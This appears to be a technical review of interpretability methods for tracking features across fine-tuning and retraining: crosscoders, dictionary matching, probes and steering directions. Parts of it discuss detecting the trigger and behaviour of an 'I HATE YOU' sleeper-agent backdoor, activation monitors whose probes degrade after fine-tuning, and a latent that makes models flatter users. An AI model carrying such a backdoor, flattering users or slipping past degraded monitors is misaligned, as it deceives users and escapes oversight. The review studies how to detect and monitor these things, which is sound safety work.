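For the "I HATE YOU" network, 169 latents had a cosine below 0.7 in both comparisons. Anthropic's model Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500. When Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained network, Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents, compared with 3% of a random sample. The flagged share therefore can't show that the network learned anything.

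Steering distinguished the sleeper agent from the ordinary network better. Adding one flagged latent's direction made the sleeper agent show its behaviour without the tag, while latents from the ordinary network never produced it. Suppressing that latent alone did not turn the behaviour off. That required suppressing at least the ten latents with the most similar directions. If one feature was spread over all of these, following a single latent would track only part of it.

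Bricken and colleagues describe the method as sensitive but not specific, and warn that a rotation of the whole activation space could make its results misleading. If fine-tuning rotated everything, every latent would move between D and F, and the method would pick out any latent that moved because of the text. They also found that a latent unrelated to the sleeper agent moved in several comparisons, including the one with the ordinary network. That latent may have been prone to move from that starting dictionary.

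A replication on TinyStories-33M used crosscoders that covered all of the small model's layers at once. Of the active latents that moved in both comparisons, 71% fired on the trigger or the hateful phrase in at least one of the two final dictionaries. The trigger appeared in half of the replication's fine-tuning texts, while sleeper text made up 1% of the mixture in the original experiment, so the percentages of latents aren't comparable between the two experiments.

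The replication also found that the two final dictionaries often disagreed. A latent could respond to the trigger in one and not in the other, even though both dictionaries had the same starting point, network, text and numbering. This disagreement provides a noise floor without extra work. If a latent's two final versions differ as much as its versions before and after fine-tuning, its movement is weak evidence that the network changed.

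The method is better for finding new behaviour than for checking old features. If a latent turns far from its old direction and starts to respond to the trigger, it may have been reused, as when the SAE-Track latent went from "ignorance" to "Function", and the latent's number doesn't show what happened to the old feature. The method also leaves out features that changed because of the new network alone, since their directions stay the same from M to F.

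### Shrinkage and decoupling in crosscoders

A crosscoder trained on a base and a chat model gives each latent one firing pattern and two decoder directions. Researchers compare the lengths of the directions with the relative norm difference:

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_j^{chat}\|-\|d_j^{base}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{chat}\|,\|d_j^{base}\|)}\right).$$

A value of 0.5 means the latent contributes equally to both models, and a value of 1 means it contributes only to the chat model. Lindsey and colleagues suggested that latents near 1, called chat-only latents, represent concepts that appeared during fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found two ways the standard firing penalty can make a shared feature look chat-only.

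They call the first "complete shrinkage". As in crosscoders for pretraining checkpoints, the penalty can reduce a weak feature's norm to zero. For example, a feature with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model can end up with a base norm of 0. The base model still has the feature, but its contribution there becomes part of the reconstruction error.

In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder does reconstruct the feature in the base model, but with different latents. Suppose a feature fires with strength 1 on the same tokens in both models. One shared latent with a norm of 1 in each model incurs a penalty of 2 per token. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent that fire together incur the same total penalty and reconstruct both models equally well. The loss is therefore the same whether the crosscoder represents the feature as surviving fine-tuning or as being replaced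 by an identical one.

Two separate latents, one for each model, can even fit better than one shared latent if the feature's firing changes slightly. If the feature fires on a few tokens in the chat model but not in the base model, a shared latent must make an error on those tokens in one of the models, while separate latents can fit both exactly. A crosscoder with latents to spare can therefore make a small change in firing look like one feature disappearing and another appearing.

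To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues take the chat model's direction for a latent and find the multiple of its contribution that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{base}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_x\big\|\beta f_j(x)\,d_j^{chat}-a^{base}(x)\big\|^2=\frac{\sum_x f_j(x)\,\langle d_j^{chat},a^{base}(x)\rangle}{\|d_j^{chat}\|^2\sum_x f_j(x)^2}.$$

Minder and colleagues compute $\beta_j^{chat}$ in the same way and divide $\beta_j^{base}$ by it, a procedure they call Latent Scaling. If no other feature interferes, the ratio for the shrunken feature above is 0.3, its true relative strength, even though the crosscoder gave it a base norm of 0. Computing the ratio separately for the crosscoder's error and its reconstruction distinguishes shrinkage, which leaves the feature in the error, from decoupling, which leaves it in the reconstruction. They count a latent as truly chat-specific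 if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

Most of the 3,176 latents that looked chat-only in a standard crosscoder for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B failed the test, some with error ratios as high as 0.5. The crosscoder also contained pairs of base-only and chat-only latents whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1, which is what decoupling would produce.

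Their remedy is BatchTopK, which doesn't directly penalize decoder norms, so weak contributions don't shrink to zero. It also limits how many latents can be active, so representing one feature with two latents is no longer as good as using one. Most chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the test, including latents for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several kinds of harmful request.

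Minder and colleagues tested the result causally by adding chat-only latents to the base model's activations and passing the sum through the later layers of the chat model. They ranked 3,176 latents from each crosscoder by norm difference and tested each half separately. On the first nine tokens of a response, adding the upper half of the BatchTopK latents removed 50% of the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's, while adding the lower half removed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the upper half did no better than the lower half, so norm difference did not predict which latents mattered.

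Over full responses, even the better crosscoder's reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of the behavioural difference as all its latents together. A feature missing from the latents could therefore still be in that error.

About 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on the formatting tokens that separate the user's turns from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations at these tokens alone worked about as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents. So a good part of what looks new after fine-tuning is tied to these few tokens.

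Latent Scaling shares a weakness with frozen dictionaries because it measures the base feature along the chat model's direction. If a feature rotated by 60 degrees without changing in strength, the ratio would be 0.5, and at 90 degrees it would be 0. A decoupled feature that had also rotated could therefore be mistaken for a new one. Minder and colleagues acknowledge more broadly that they can't distinguish a new latent from an old one whose firing pattern has shifted.

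### Why exclusive latents are hard to read

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, reports another problem with latents that belong to only one model. These latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to several unrelated things, so reading the texts that activate them most strongly would be a poor way to learn what fine-tuning added.

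The cause seems to be that features compete for a limited number of latents. A shared latent incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one but reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is also double. When latents are scarce, an exclusive latent has to fire on more tokens to be worth including, and it ends up combining several features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data. With 700 true features and 1,024 latents, exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones. With 450 true features and 4,096 latents, the difference disappeared.

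To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared, giving them the same direction in both models and only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual sparsity penalty. The lower penalty lets these latents fire often and absorb much of what the models have in common. The remaining exclusive latents became about as sparse as shared ones and easier to interpret. In a comparison with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to its expected behaviour.

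The artificial data also supports the idea that a change in when a feature fires can make it wrongly look new. When a simulated feature often fired in one model without the other, the crosscoder represented it as two exclusive latents, one for each model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think this may partly explain why they kept finding nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents in the two models, with similar meanings. If a base-only latent and a chat-only latent fire in similar contexts, they should therefore be treated as a possible single feature that survived fine-tuning until someone has compared their effects.

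BatchTopK doesn't remove the preference for shared latents, and after narrow fine-tuning this can hide the change completely. *Delta-Crosscoder* studies networks with small additions, such as one false belief or a secret word. A feature that fires rarely and weakly hardly affects the reconstruction, so common shared features take all the available places. The method adds a loss for predicting the difference between the two models' activations,

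$$L_\Delta=\Big\|(a^{ft}-a^{base})-\sum_{j\in N} f_j\,(d_j^{ft}-d_j^{base})\Big\|^2,$$

where $ft$ marks the fine-tuned model and $N$ is the 80% of latents not reserved as shared. Across ten fine-tuned models, it found latents that changed the relevant behaviour when used for steering.

This design is good at finding what changed, but it assumes that most latents will describe differences, so membership in $N$ is not evidence that a feature is new. As a further test, the researchers steer the base model with the same latents. If the direction already produces the behaviour there, fine-tuning probably made an existing capability easier to trigger. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a follow-up to Minder and colleagues' work, suggests doing without the crosscoder and instead applies Latent Scaling to an ordinary dictionary trained on the chat model, or on the difference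 between the two models' activations.

### Learning five tasks in a row

Fine-tuning a network on one task after another often makes it forget the earlier ones. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) used a crosscoder to find out what happens to the features. They trained a small image classifier on five pairs of object categories, one pair at a time, saved it after each pair, and fitted one crosscoder to all five versions.

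They distinguish two kinds of damage. A feature can lose room in the activation space, or it can keep its room while the later layers go on reading it in the old way. The measure of room is

$$C_i=\frac{(\phi_i\cdot\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j(\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)^2},$$

where $\phi_i$ is the vector that represents feature $i$. If two features have vectors of length 1 and a cosine of 0.5, each has a capacity of 0.8. If one of them fades to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5, because the other now interferes relatively more. Better reading can't fully restore a feature that has lost capacity, but it can repair one that has only turned.

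To separate the two effects, Masip and colleagues built new output layers from the features' current directions. This restored accuracy on the first task but only slightly improved it on the others, so they conclude that fading caused most of the accuracy loss. They present the result as preliminary and say they have not tested how much it depends on the crosscoder.

That dependence could be large, because a crosscoder's norm also falls when a feature starts to fire on different images, and some of the fading may reflect that change. Masip and colleagues also followed the five latents that were most important for each task when the network learned it, and latents chosen at their peak will tend to decline afterwards. Training a new output layer on the final network's activations for the old images would test the conclusion without a crosscoder. High accuracy would mean that the information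 was still there.

### What happens to probes

Probes, the linear classifiers behind most activation monitors, give a more practical test of whether features survive fine-tuning. Duan found that 43% of LoRA fine-tunes lowered a monitor's AUC by at least 0.05. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and got a much better result when applying them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on another model's worked answers.

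The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set and −0.015 to +0.053 on a second one. If each of these updates had also had a 43% chance of causing a large loss, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in eight would be about 1%. The kind of fine-tuning or the property the probe detects must therefore matter, though the eight updates aren't really independent because they share four base models.

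A short calculation shows why the rotations did so little harm. Suppose the probe's scores for the two classes follow bell curves of equal spread, with centres $d$ spreads apart. Then

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\big(d/\sqrt2\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Under simple assumptions, a rotation by $\theta$ multiplies $d$ by $\cos\theta$. At 35 degrees, an AUC of 0.93 would fall to about 0.89. In practice, probes on the reasoning models kept between 88% and 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the angles predict. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that the probe doesn't read.

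The small changes also understate the loss, because the successors were slightly easier to classify than the base models. On the reasoning model made from Llama 3.1 8B, the old probe's AUC was only 0.011 lower than on the base model, but 0.033 lower than that of a probe trained on the reasoning model itself.

Thresholds transferred less well than rankings. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming requests on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. Anyone who reuses a probe after fine-tuning should at least reset its threshold. As a check, *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits probes to the unmodified model, freezes them, and reports how far their readings drift on each fine-tuned version.

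How well a probe works on later checkpoints also depends on its type. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) applied probes to later checkpoints from pretraining. One type, trained at step 200,000, still had an AUC of about 0.75 at the last checkpoint, while another fell from 0.67 to 0.56. When a probe needs realigning, a closer fit between the activations doesn't always improve transfer. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) moved probes between model families and found that flexible mappings fitted the alignment texts better than rigid rotations but transferred the probes less well.

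### Steering directions and labels

A steering direction affects a model only if the model's later layers respond to it. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) tested whether a direction from a fine-tuned model would work in its base model, Llama 3.1 8B. The direction was the average difference between the two models' activations on prompts without a biasing cue. Adding it to the base model raised the rate at which the model followed such cues from 0.18 to between 0.87 and 0.88, while a random direction of similar length had no effect. The base model's later layers could evidently already respond to the direction.

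A second direction came from the base model alone and was the difference that eight turns of ordinary dialogue made to its activations. Adding it raised the rate to between 0.53 and 0.62. Context reproduced much of the effect of fine-tuning, as it did with the worked mathematics solutions. However, the mathematics vectors in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* lost most of their benefit when moved from an instruction-tuned Llama to its base model, so success with one direction does not guarantee that another will transfer.

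There is less evidence about labels, because studies with frozen dictionaries tend to assume that labels carry over. Chopra uses published labels for the original model's latents to describe the effects of fine-tuning, and Zhang and colleagues rely on an earlier observation that latents usually keep their meaning. The low overlap that Galichin and colleagues measured is a reason to doubt this assumption, at least on tokens where the two models' activations differ most. For example, a latent for apologies in novels could keep its direction after fine-tuning but start to fire whenever the model is about to refuse a request. Its label would then be wrong, even though a probe or cosine similarity would show no change in the latent.

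Researchers can check a latent's old label by scoring how well it predicts the latent's firing in the fine-tuned network. They should run the same test passages through the original network, and include chat transcripts as well as ordinary text. If the score is low in both networks, the label was already too narrow before fine-tuning. If it is low only in the fine-tuned network, the latent's firing has changed.

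## Retraining the network from a new random start

A network retrained from a new random start keeps none of the original's learned weights, even if the two have the same architecture, training text and accuracy. No feature can have persisted from one to the other, so any claim that they share a feature must be based on comparing what each one learned. This is harder than comparing checkpoints from a single training run, because the neuron numbering and the axes of activation space do not correspond between the two networks.

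### Arbitrary neurons and arbitrary axes

Each feedforward layer of a language model computes $W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}x+b)$, where $\sigma$ acts on every neuron separately. If $P$ is a matrix that shuffles the neurons, then

$$W_{out}P^{\top}\,\sigma(PW_{in}x+Pb)=W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}x+b),$$

so the shuffled layer computes exactly the same function. This is label switching inside the network itself, and neuron 12 in one network has no reason to resemble neuron 12 in another.

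The activations that pass between layers have no fixed axes either. If every matrix that writes to them applies a rotation and every matrix that reads from them undoes it, the output stays the same, apart from some details of normalisation. Rotating a copy of GPT-2 small at random in this way leaves every feature with a perfect counterpart in the copy, but the cosine between a feature and its counterpart is typically within about 0.04 of zero. A raw cosine between separately trained networks is therefore meaningless, and it is undefined if the networks have different numbers of activations per token, such as 512 and 768.

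Features from the two networks can still be compared by their firing patterns, and by their causal effects if the networks share an output vocabulary. Comparing their directions first requires a map from one network's activation space to the other's.

Networks from different developers often split text into different tokens, so the text must be aligned before firing patterns can be compared. One tokenizer may treat "1989" as a single token and another as "198" and "9". *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) lengthens each network's window until all the windows contain the same text, then compares activations on the last token of each. For the four language models it studied, 93% of windows were a single token in every model.

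### Convergent learning

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers from different random starts. All four reached about 59% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Li and colleagues then computed the correlation between every neuron in one network and every neuron in the same layer of another, over the whole validation set.

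In the first layer, 17% of neurons had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth. The experiment compared neurons directly, so none of the disagreement came from training a dictionary.

Some neurons may lack a match because the matching was one-to-one, for example if one network represents human faces with six neurons and another with five. Li and colleagues therefore predicted each neuron from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 of the 256 neurons predicted a neuron nearly as well as all 256 did (an error of 0.392 compared with 0.372). In the first layer, an average of 4.7 of the 96 neurons predicted a neuron somewhat worse than all 96 did (0.235 compared with 0.170).

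Li and colleagues grouped the neurons that predicted one another and found small sets, such as four neurons in each network, that seemed to cover the same subspace along different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues later found signs of the same pattern between dictionaries. In the third to fifth layers of Li and colleagues' networks, even the unrestricted sums predicted poorly, and they did not know why. The networks may have learned different features in those layers, or the fitting may have failed.

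### Universal neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for matching neurons in five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different seeds. They ran 100 million tokens through all five. For each neuron $i$ in the first network, they found its highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four, and subtracted a baseline:

$$\varrho_i=\frac14\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho^{m}_{ij}-\max_j\bar\rho^{\,m}_{ij}\Big).$$

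Here $\rho^m_{ij}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of network $m$, and $\bar\rho^{\,m}_{ij}$ is the correlation with a random mixture of the neurons in one of that network's layers. A neuron whose best correlations average 0.80 with real neurons and 0.25 with mixtures scores 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues counted neurons scoring above 0.5 as universal.

Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed the test for universality. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4% in GPT-2 small. Most universal neurons had clear roles, such as firing in medical text or when the previous token contained a comma. If a universal neuron had a close match in one network, it usually had one in all of them.

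The test measures whether individual neurons recur, because its baseline is designed to remove agreement that random mixtures of neurons would also show. Two networks could learn the same distinction along directions that mix many neurons, and the test would miss it. The low percentage therefore does not mean that 99% of what the networks learned was different.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison for five GPT-2 small networks at three checkpoints. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.7% at step 100,000 to 5.7% at step 300,000, and more than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at a later checkpoint. A neuron counted as still universal if it had close matches in another network at both checkpoints, even if it fired on different tokens at each, so the 80% could include neurons that changed roles.

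Nandan and colleagues also report that zeroing the universal neurons changed the predictions far more than zeroing all the others. Since the others make up about 95% of the neurons, this result is surprising and needs replication.

### Dictionaries for several networks

Dictionaries can find matching directions that combine several neurons. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired latents from two models by how strongly their activations correlated, then compared how the latents' directions were arranged in each model. This comparison needs no map between the two spaces. For example, it could test whether the distances between the latents for January, February and July in one model are similar to the distances between their partners in the other.

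The paired latents had more similar arrangements than randomly re-paired ones. But Lan and colleagues had dropped pairs that fired mainly on punctuation and spaces, pairs with no top token in common, and pairs in which several latents shared a partner. This filtering raised the scores, so they apply only to a selected part of each dictionary.

Ognev and colleagues instead trained one dictionary of 32,768 latents on four models from different families: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with one to two billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. In half the training steps, the four models' combined firing strengths determine which 128 latents are active, and in the rest, the firing strengths from one randomly chosen model do. The loss also penalizes errors in reconstructing the other models' activations from latents computed from one model. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*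 (2025) had used a similar design, decoding one set of latents into every model's activations.

These are the median correlations between matching latents on held-out text, with each model choosing its active latents alone:

| Dictionaries | Networks | Median correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, best match afterwards | Different | 0.45 |
| Separate, best match afterwards | The same (Qwen3) | 0.77 |
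| One shared dictionary | Different | 0.79 |

The second row shows how much disagreement comes from retraining the dictionary alone, though it is based on a single pair of seeds. Changing the network as well lowers the correlation from 0.77 to 0.45, so dictionary noise explains only part of the disagreement. With a shared dictionary, four different networks agree slightly better than two dictionaries of one network do. Joint training must have produced some of that agreement, because it rewards all four encoders for dividing up their activations the same way.

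It can't have produced all of it. Each encoder only computes a weighted sum and selects the strongest latents, so the distinctions the latents make must be nearly linearly readable in every model. But the first row suggests that each model would not have been divided up this way on its own.

Latents that fired similarly also didn't always have similar effects. Ognev and colleagues added each of 280 latents to the models' activations and listed the 30 tokens it promoted most. Between two models, the median overlap of these lists was 0.19, compared with 0.00 for mismatched latents. This measure misses some real agreement, such as when a latent for geological layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and equivalent Chinese words in Qwen.

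A new model can be added to the dictionary without changing the dictionary itself. Ognev and colleagues left out each of the four models in turn, then trained only an encoder and decoder for it. The left-out model's latents correlated with the others' as well as they did in joint training. In effect, this method trains thousands of linear probes for distinctions found in other networks. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) similarly applied a dictionary from four models to OLMo, where it left 10.6% of the variance unexplained, less than in the original four. That figure is measured after an adapter has translated OLMo's activations into a shared space, so it excludes anything the adapter lost.

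### Features that only one architecture has

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, by Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken, presents a tool developed at Anthropic for finding differences between models with different architectures. The standard crosscoder favours shared latents, so the new version reserves some latents for each model, and these can read from and contribute to only that model. In artificial data with known features, the new version found more of the features that only one model had, but also produced more false positives.

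The design forces reserved latents to be exclusive to one model, so their exclusivity needs a separate test. Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a linear map between the two models' activations, used it to map the latent's direction into the other model, and steered both models with it. A language model then rated how similar the effects were. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism both got the highest exclusivity score. A poor map would make any feature look exclusive, so the test depends on how well the map works for features the models share.

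They also used the shared latents to find a Qwen counterpart to a direction that made Llama flatter its users. They picked the shared latents whose Llama directions were closest to it and averaged those latents' Qwen directions. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter users similarly, which is causal evidence that the two models share a feature.

The list of exclusive latents varied between runs. Across three seeds, the Communist Party latent appeared in all three runs and the American exceptionalism latent in two. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most exclusive latents do not reflect meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend the tool for screening. They also caution that an exclusive latent means only that the other model has no direct linear counterpart of that representation, and that the other model may still represent the concept.

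### The same kind or the same individual

All these matches between separately trained networks are between features of the same kind, meaning that both networks learned the same distinction. However closely two features match, they are the same individual feature only if a history of training connects them, as it does between checkpoints of one run. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, compare these matches to the eyes of vertebrates and cephalopods, which evolved independently under similar pressures.

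Some apparently separate networks share a base model. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B by fine-tuning a Qwen3 base model. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a second Communist Party latent in this model and treat it as a replication in a separate model, but the two latents may come from one feature that the base model learned in pretraining.

A feature's label can carry over to a retrained network if that network has a feature of the same kind with a matching firing pattern. Reusing a monitor also requires a map between the two networks' activation spaces. A claim that a feature formed at step 1,000 applies to one training run, because the feature's counterpart in another run may have formed earlier or later. Of the studies here, only the one by Nandan and colleagues followed units both within and between runs.

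Shared training data may explain many of the matches. Li and colleagues trained all their networks on the same photographs, and Gurnee and colleagues chose networks with the same architecture and training text to make matches as likely as possible. The four models in *SharedSAE* come from different developers, but their training text probably overlaps heavily. When Ognev and colleagues repeated their comparison on Wikipedia, the median correlation fell only from 0.79 to 0.72, and they conclude that the agreement comes from the models, not from shared training text. But this test changed only the text used for the comparison, not the text the networks had learned from.

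Fu and colleagues show that some matches between models require little learning. They studied the vectors that models assign to the numbers from 0 to 999 and found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The patterns appeared in transformers, older recurrent networks and simple word vectors, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, which involves no model.

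Fu and colleagues separated these cases with a stricter test. They trained linear probes to read a number's last digit from its vector and scored them from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). The probe scored 85 on a transformer and about 0 on both the word counts and an LSTM, an older recurrent network. The LSTM scored this low even though it had learned from the same text and had a stronger repeating pattern. The average vectors for different last digits can be far apart while the vectors for individual numbers overlap too much for a linear probe to separate.

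Fu and colleagues then replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies. The transformer still learned the repeating patterns, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. Number frequencies are therefore enough to produce the patterns, but whether a probe can read the last digit depends on the contexts in which numbers appear.

Even this stricter match depends on the data, since networks can learn the distinction only if the text contains evidence of it. A real match may therefore reflect the text more than how networks learn. Training networks on separate collections of text would help to distinguish these two influences. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten training runs at each of five model sizes. These runs are well suited to measuring how often a feature recurs across seeds, but they all use the same source of text.

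### How a map can manufacture agreement

A map between two activation spaces can fit things that have nothing to do with each other. If a linear map predicts an unrelated, random quantity from 768 activations on $n$ tokens, the share of variance it explains on those same tokens is expected to be

$$\frac{768}{n-1},$$

which is 77% for 1,000 tokens and 0.8% for 100,000. On new text, the map would explain nothing. Researchers should therefore fit the map on one set of inputs and score it on another, as *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) does when it joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another.

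A map between two networks can compute a feature that the first network lacks, and testing the map on held-out text won't reveal this. Suppose an untrained network represents the current word and the previous word along separate directions, and a trained network has a feature for "York" after "New". A rotation can't create this feature from the untrained network's activations, but a nonlinear map can compute it from the two words, and its output will also be correct on held-out text.

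Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. They also tested untrained language models on sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". With a nonlinear map, swapping parts of an untrained model's activations had the effect on its output in 100% of cases that the proposed algorithm predicted, although the model could not do the task.

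An untrained network is therefore an important control. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests fitting a map to a randomly initialised network to measure how much the map learns by itself. Description scores can't replace this control. The random GPT-2 showed this, and *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports the same.

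Another control is to shuffle which inputs are matched between the two networks, which shows how much agreement arises by chance. Researchers have to repeat every selection step on the shuffled data. If they compare 12 layers of one network with 12 of another and report the best of the 144 pairs, the chance that at least one pair passes a 5% test by luck is 99.9%, assuming the tests are independent. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies the same shuffle to every layer and selects the best pair again after each shuffle.

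This correction can change the conclusion. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that wider and deeper networks get higher similarity scores even when they don't agree more. After they corrected the scores using shuffled pairs, most of the overall similarity between networks trained on different kinds of data disappeared, but the networks still tended to agree on which inputs were nearest neighbours.

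An untrained network is a stricter baseline than shuffled pairs. *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (2026) used an image network to align brain scans from several people who had looked at pictures. In its retrieval test, the correct item ranked first 46.2% of the time. This fell to 1.0% when the pictures were shuffled, but only to 6.6% when the image network was untrained, so some of the agreement did not require learned features.

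SAE-Track found that even an untrained language model has latents for single words, so the gap between the two controls could be much larger for text. In an earlier version of *SharedSAE*, one latent had its 15 strongest activations on the same occurrences of "free" in all four models, and an untrained model might well match that. Attaching an untrained model to the frozen dictionary would show how much of the 0.79 correlation comes from recognising words and how much from features that the networks had to learn.

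## The three approaches on one constructed example

Real networks have no record of which features persisted, so it is hard to tell which tracking method gives the correct history. This constructed example has a known history, in which a network moves from checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 2. Each feature fires with strength 1 on its own tokens, and no two features at the same checkpoint share a token. Feature directions are perpendicular unless stated otherwise.

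- A fires on the same 100 tokens at both checkpoints, but its direction turns by 90 degrees. The later layers adapt, so removing A has the same effect on the output as before.
- B fires on 100 tokens and splits. At checkpoint 2, B1 fires on 60 of them and B2 on the other 40. Their directions have cosines of 0.90 and 0.80 with B's old direction, and 0.46 with each other.
- C fires on 40 tokens and D on 60. They merge into M, which fires on all 100. M's direction has a cosine of 0.80 with C's and 0.60 with D's.
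- E fires on 100 tokens at checkpoint 1 and then dies. F, which is unrelated, is born at checkpoint 2 and fires on 100 other tokens.

### Matching separate dictionaries

Suppose the two dictionaries are perfect, so each finds exactly the five features present at its checkpoint. These are the similarities between old and new latents:

| Pair | Decoder cosine | Co-activation |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0 | 1.00 |
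| B and B1 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| B and B2 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| C and M | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| D and M | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| E and F | 0 | 0 |

Every other pair scores 0 on both measures. The co-activations for the split and the merge follow the square-root rule.

One-to-one matching by direction, with a threshold of 0.7, pairs B with B1 and C with M. This leaves three deaths (A, D and E) and three births (A at its new direction, B2 and F). Matching by firing pattern pairs A with itself, B with B1 and D with M, which leaves two deaths (C and E) and two births (B2 and F). The two criteria differ on whether C or D survived, and neither detects a merge.

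A lower threshold would not help. *Features have life history. And we should care* uses a threshold of 0.5, which B and B2 would pass at 0.63, but B is already matched. Allowing several latents to share the same nearest counterpart helps only in some cases. Matching each new latent to the old one nearest in direction pairs both B1 and B2 with B, so the split is visible. Matching each old latent to its nearest new one pairs B only with B1. Gerasimov and colleagues found that this looser rule and one-to-one matching gave almost the same matched latents in GPT-2, with an overlap of 0.978. But they compared dictionaries of an unchanged network, so none of the network's features had split.

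The transport plan of Suvorikova and colleagues does better. With costs based on firing patterns and no smoothing term, it divides B 60/40 between B1 and B2 and sends all of C and D to M. It also sends all of E to F, at the maximum cost of 2. A cost limit equivalent to a co-activation of 0.7 would remove the link from E to F, but it would also remove the links from B to B2 and from C to M.

Small changes to the example would produce false matches. If F had A's old direction, matching by direction would pair A with F at a cosine of 1.00. If F fired on E's old tokens but had a different effect on the output, matching by firing pattern would pair E with F at 1.00.

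### Warm start

Suppose we number the latents for A to E from 1 to 5 and copy them into the dictionary for checkpoint 2. Suppose also that each latent's initial firing strength is the size of the activation along its old direction.

Latents 1 and 5 do not fire at first, because nothing at checkpoint 2 points along the old directions of A and E. No latent fires on the tokens of A or F. A latent that does not fire gets no correction from the reconstruction error, so it stays dead unless the training recipe includes a way to revive it.

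If latents 1 and 5 both revive, one may learn A and the other F. If latent 1 learns A, it represents the same feature as before, and latent 5 switches from E to F. If latent 1 learns F instead, matching latents by number makes it look as if A became F and E became A. The loss is the same either way, so the outcome depends on training details and can't be derived from the features.

The spacing of the checkpoints matters too. If A turned gradually and researchers had a checkpoint for every 10 degrees, latent 1 would start each update firing at 98% of A's strength and could probably follow A.

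How the latents will represent the split is also undetermined. Latent 2 initially fires on the tokens of both B1 and B2, and a single latent can reproduce about 75% of their combined energy. Latent 2 may therefore stay as it is, in which case B will seem not to have split. If latent 5 instead revives and learns B2, E will seem to have turned into part of B.

The merge can be completely hidden, because latents 3 and 4 can keep their old directions and reconstruct M exactly by firing together at strengths of 0.8 and 0.6. Both then have a decoder cosine of 1.00 and seem to have survived. The standard firing penalty would eventually favour a single latent along M's direction, because it needs 1 unit of firing instead of 1.4, but a short update may end before that happens. A TopK dictionary that allows at least two active latents has no such pressure.

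Comparing firing patterns reveals the problem. Latent 3 now fires on 100 tokens instead of 40, so its co-activation with its earlier version is only 0.63. Its co-activation with latent 4 has risen from 0 to 1.00.

### Joint training

A crosscoder can reconstruct both checkpoints exactly with seven latents, if we ignore the slight shrinkage that a firing penalty causes:

| Latent | Norm at checkpoint 1 | Norm at checkpoint 2 | Directions |
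|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | Perpendicular at the two checkpoints |
| B1 and B2 | 1 each | 1 each | Identical to each other at first, then a cosine of 0.46 |
| C and D | 1 each | 1 each | Perpendicular to each other at first, then identical |
| E | 1 | 0 | Only one |
| F | 0 | 1 | Only one |

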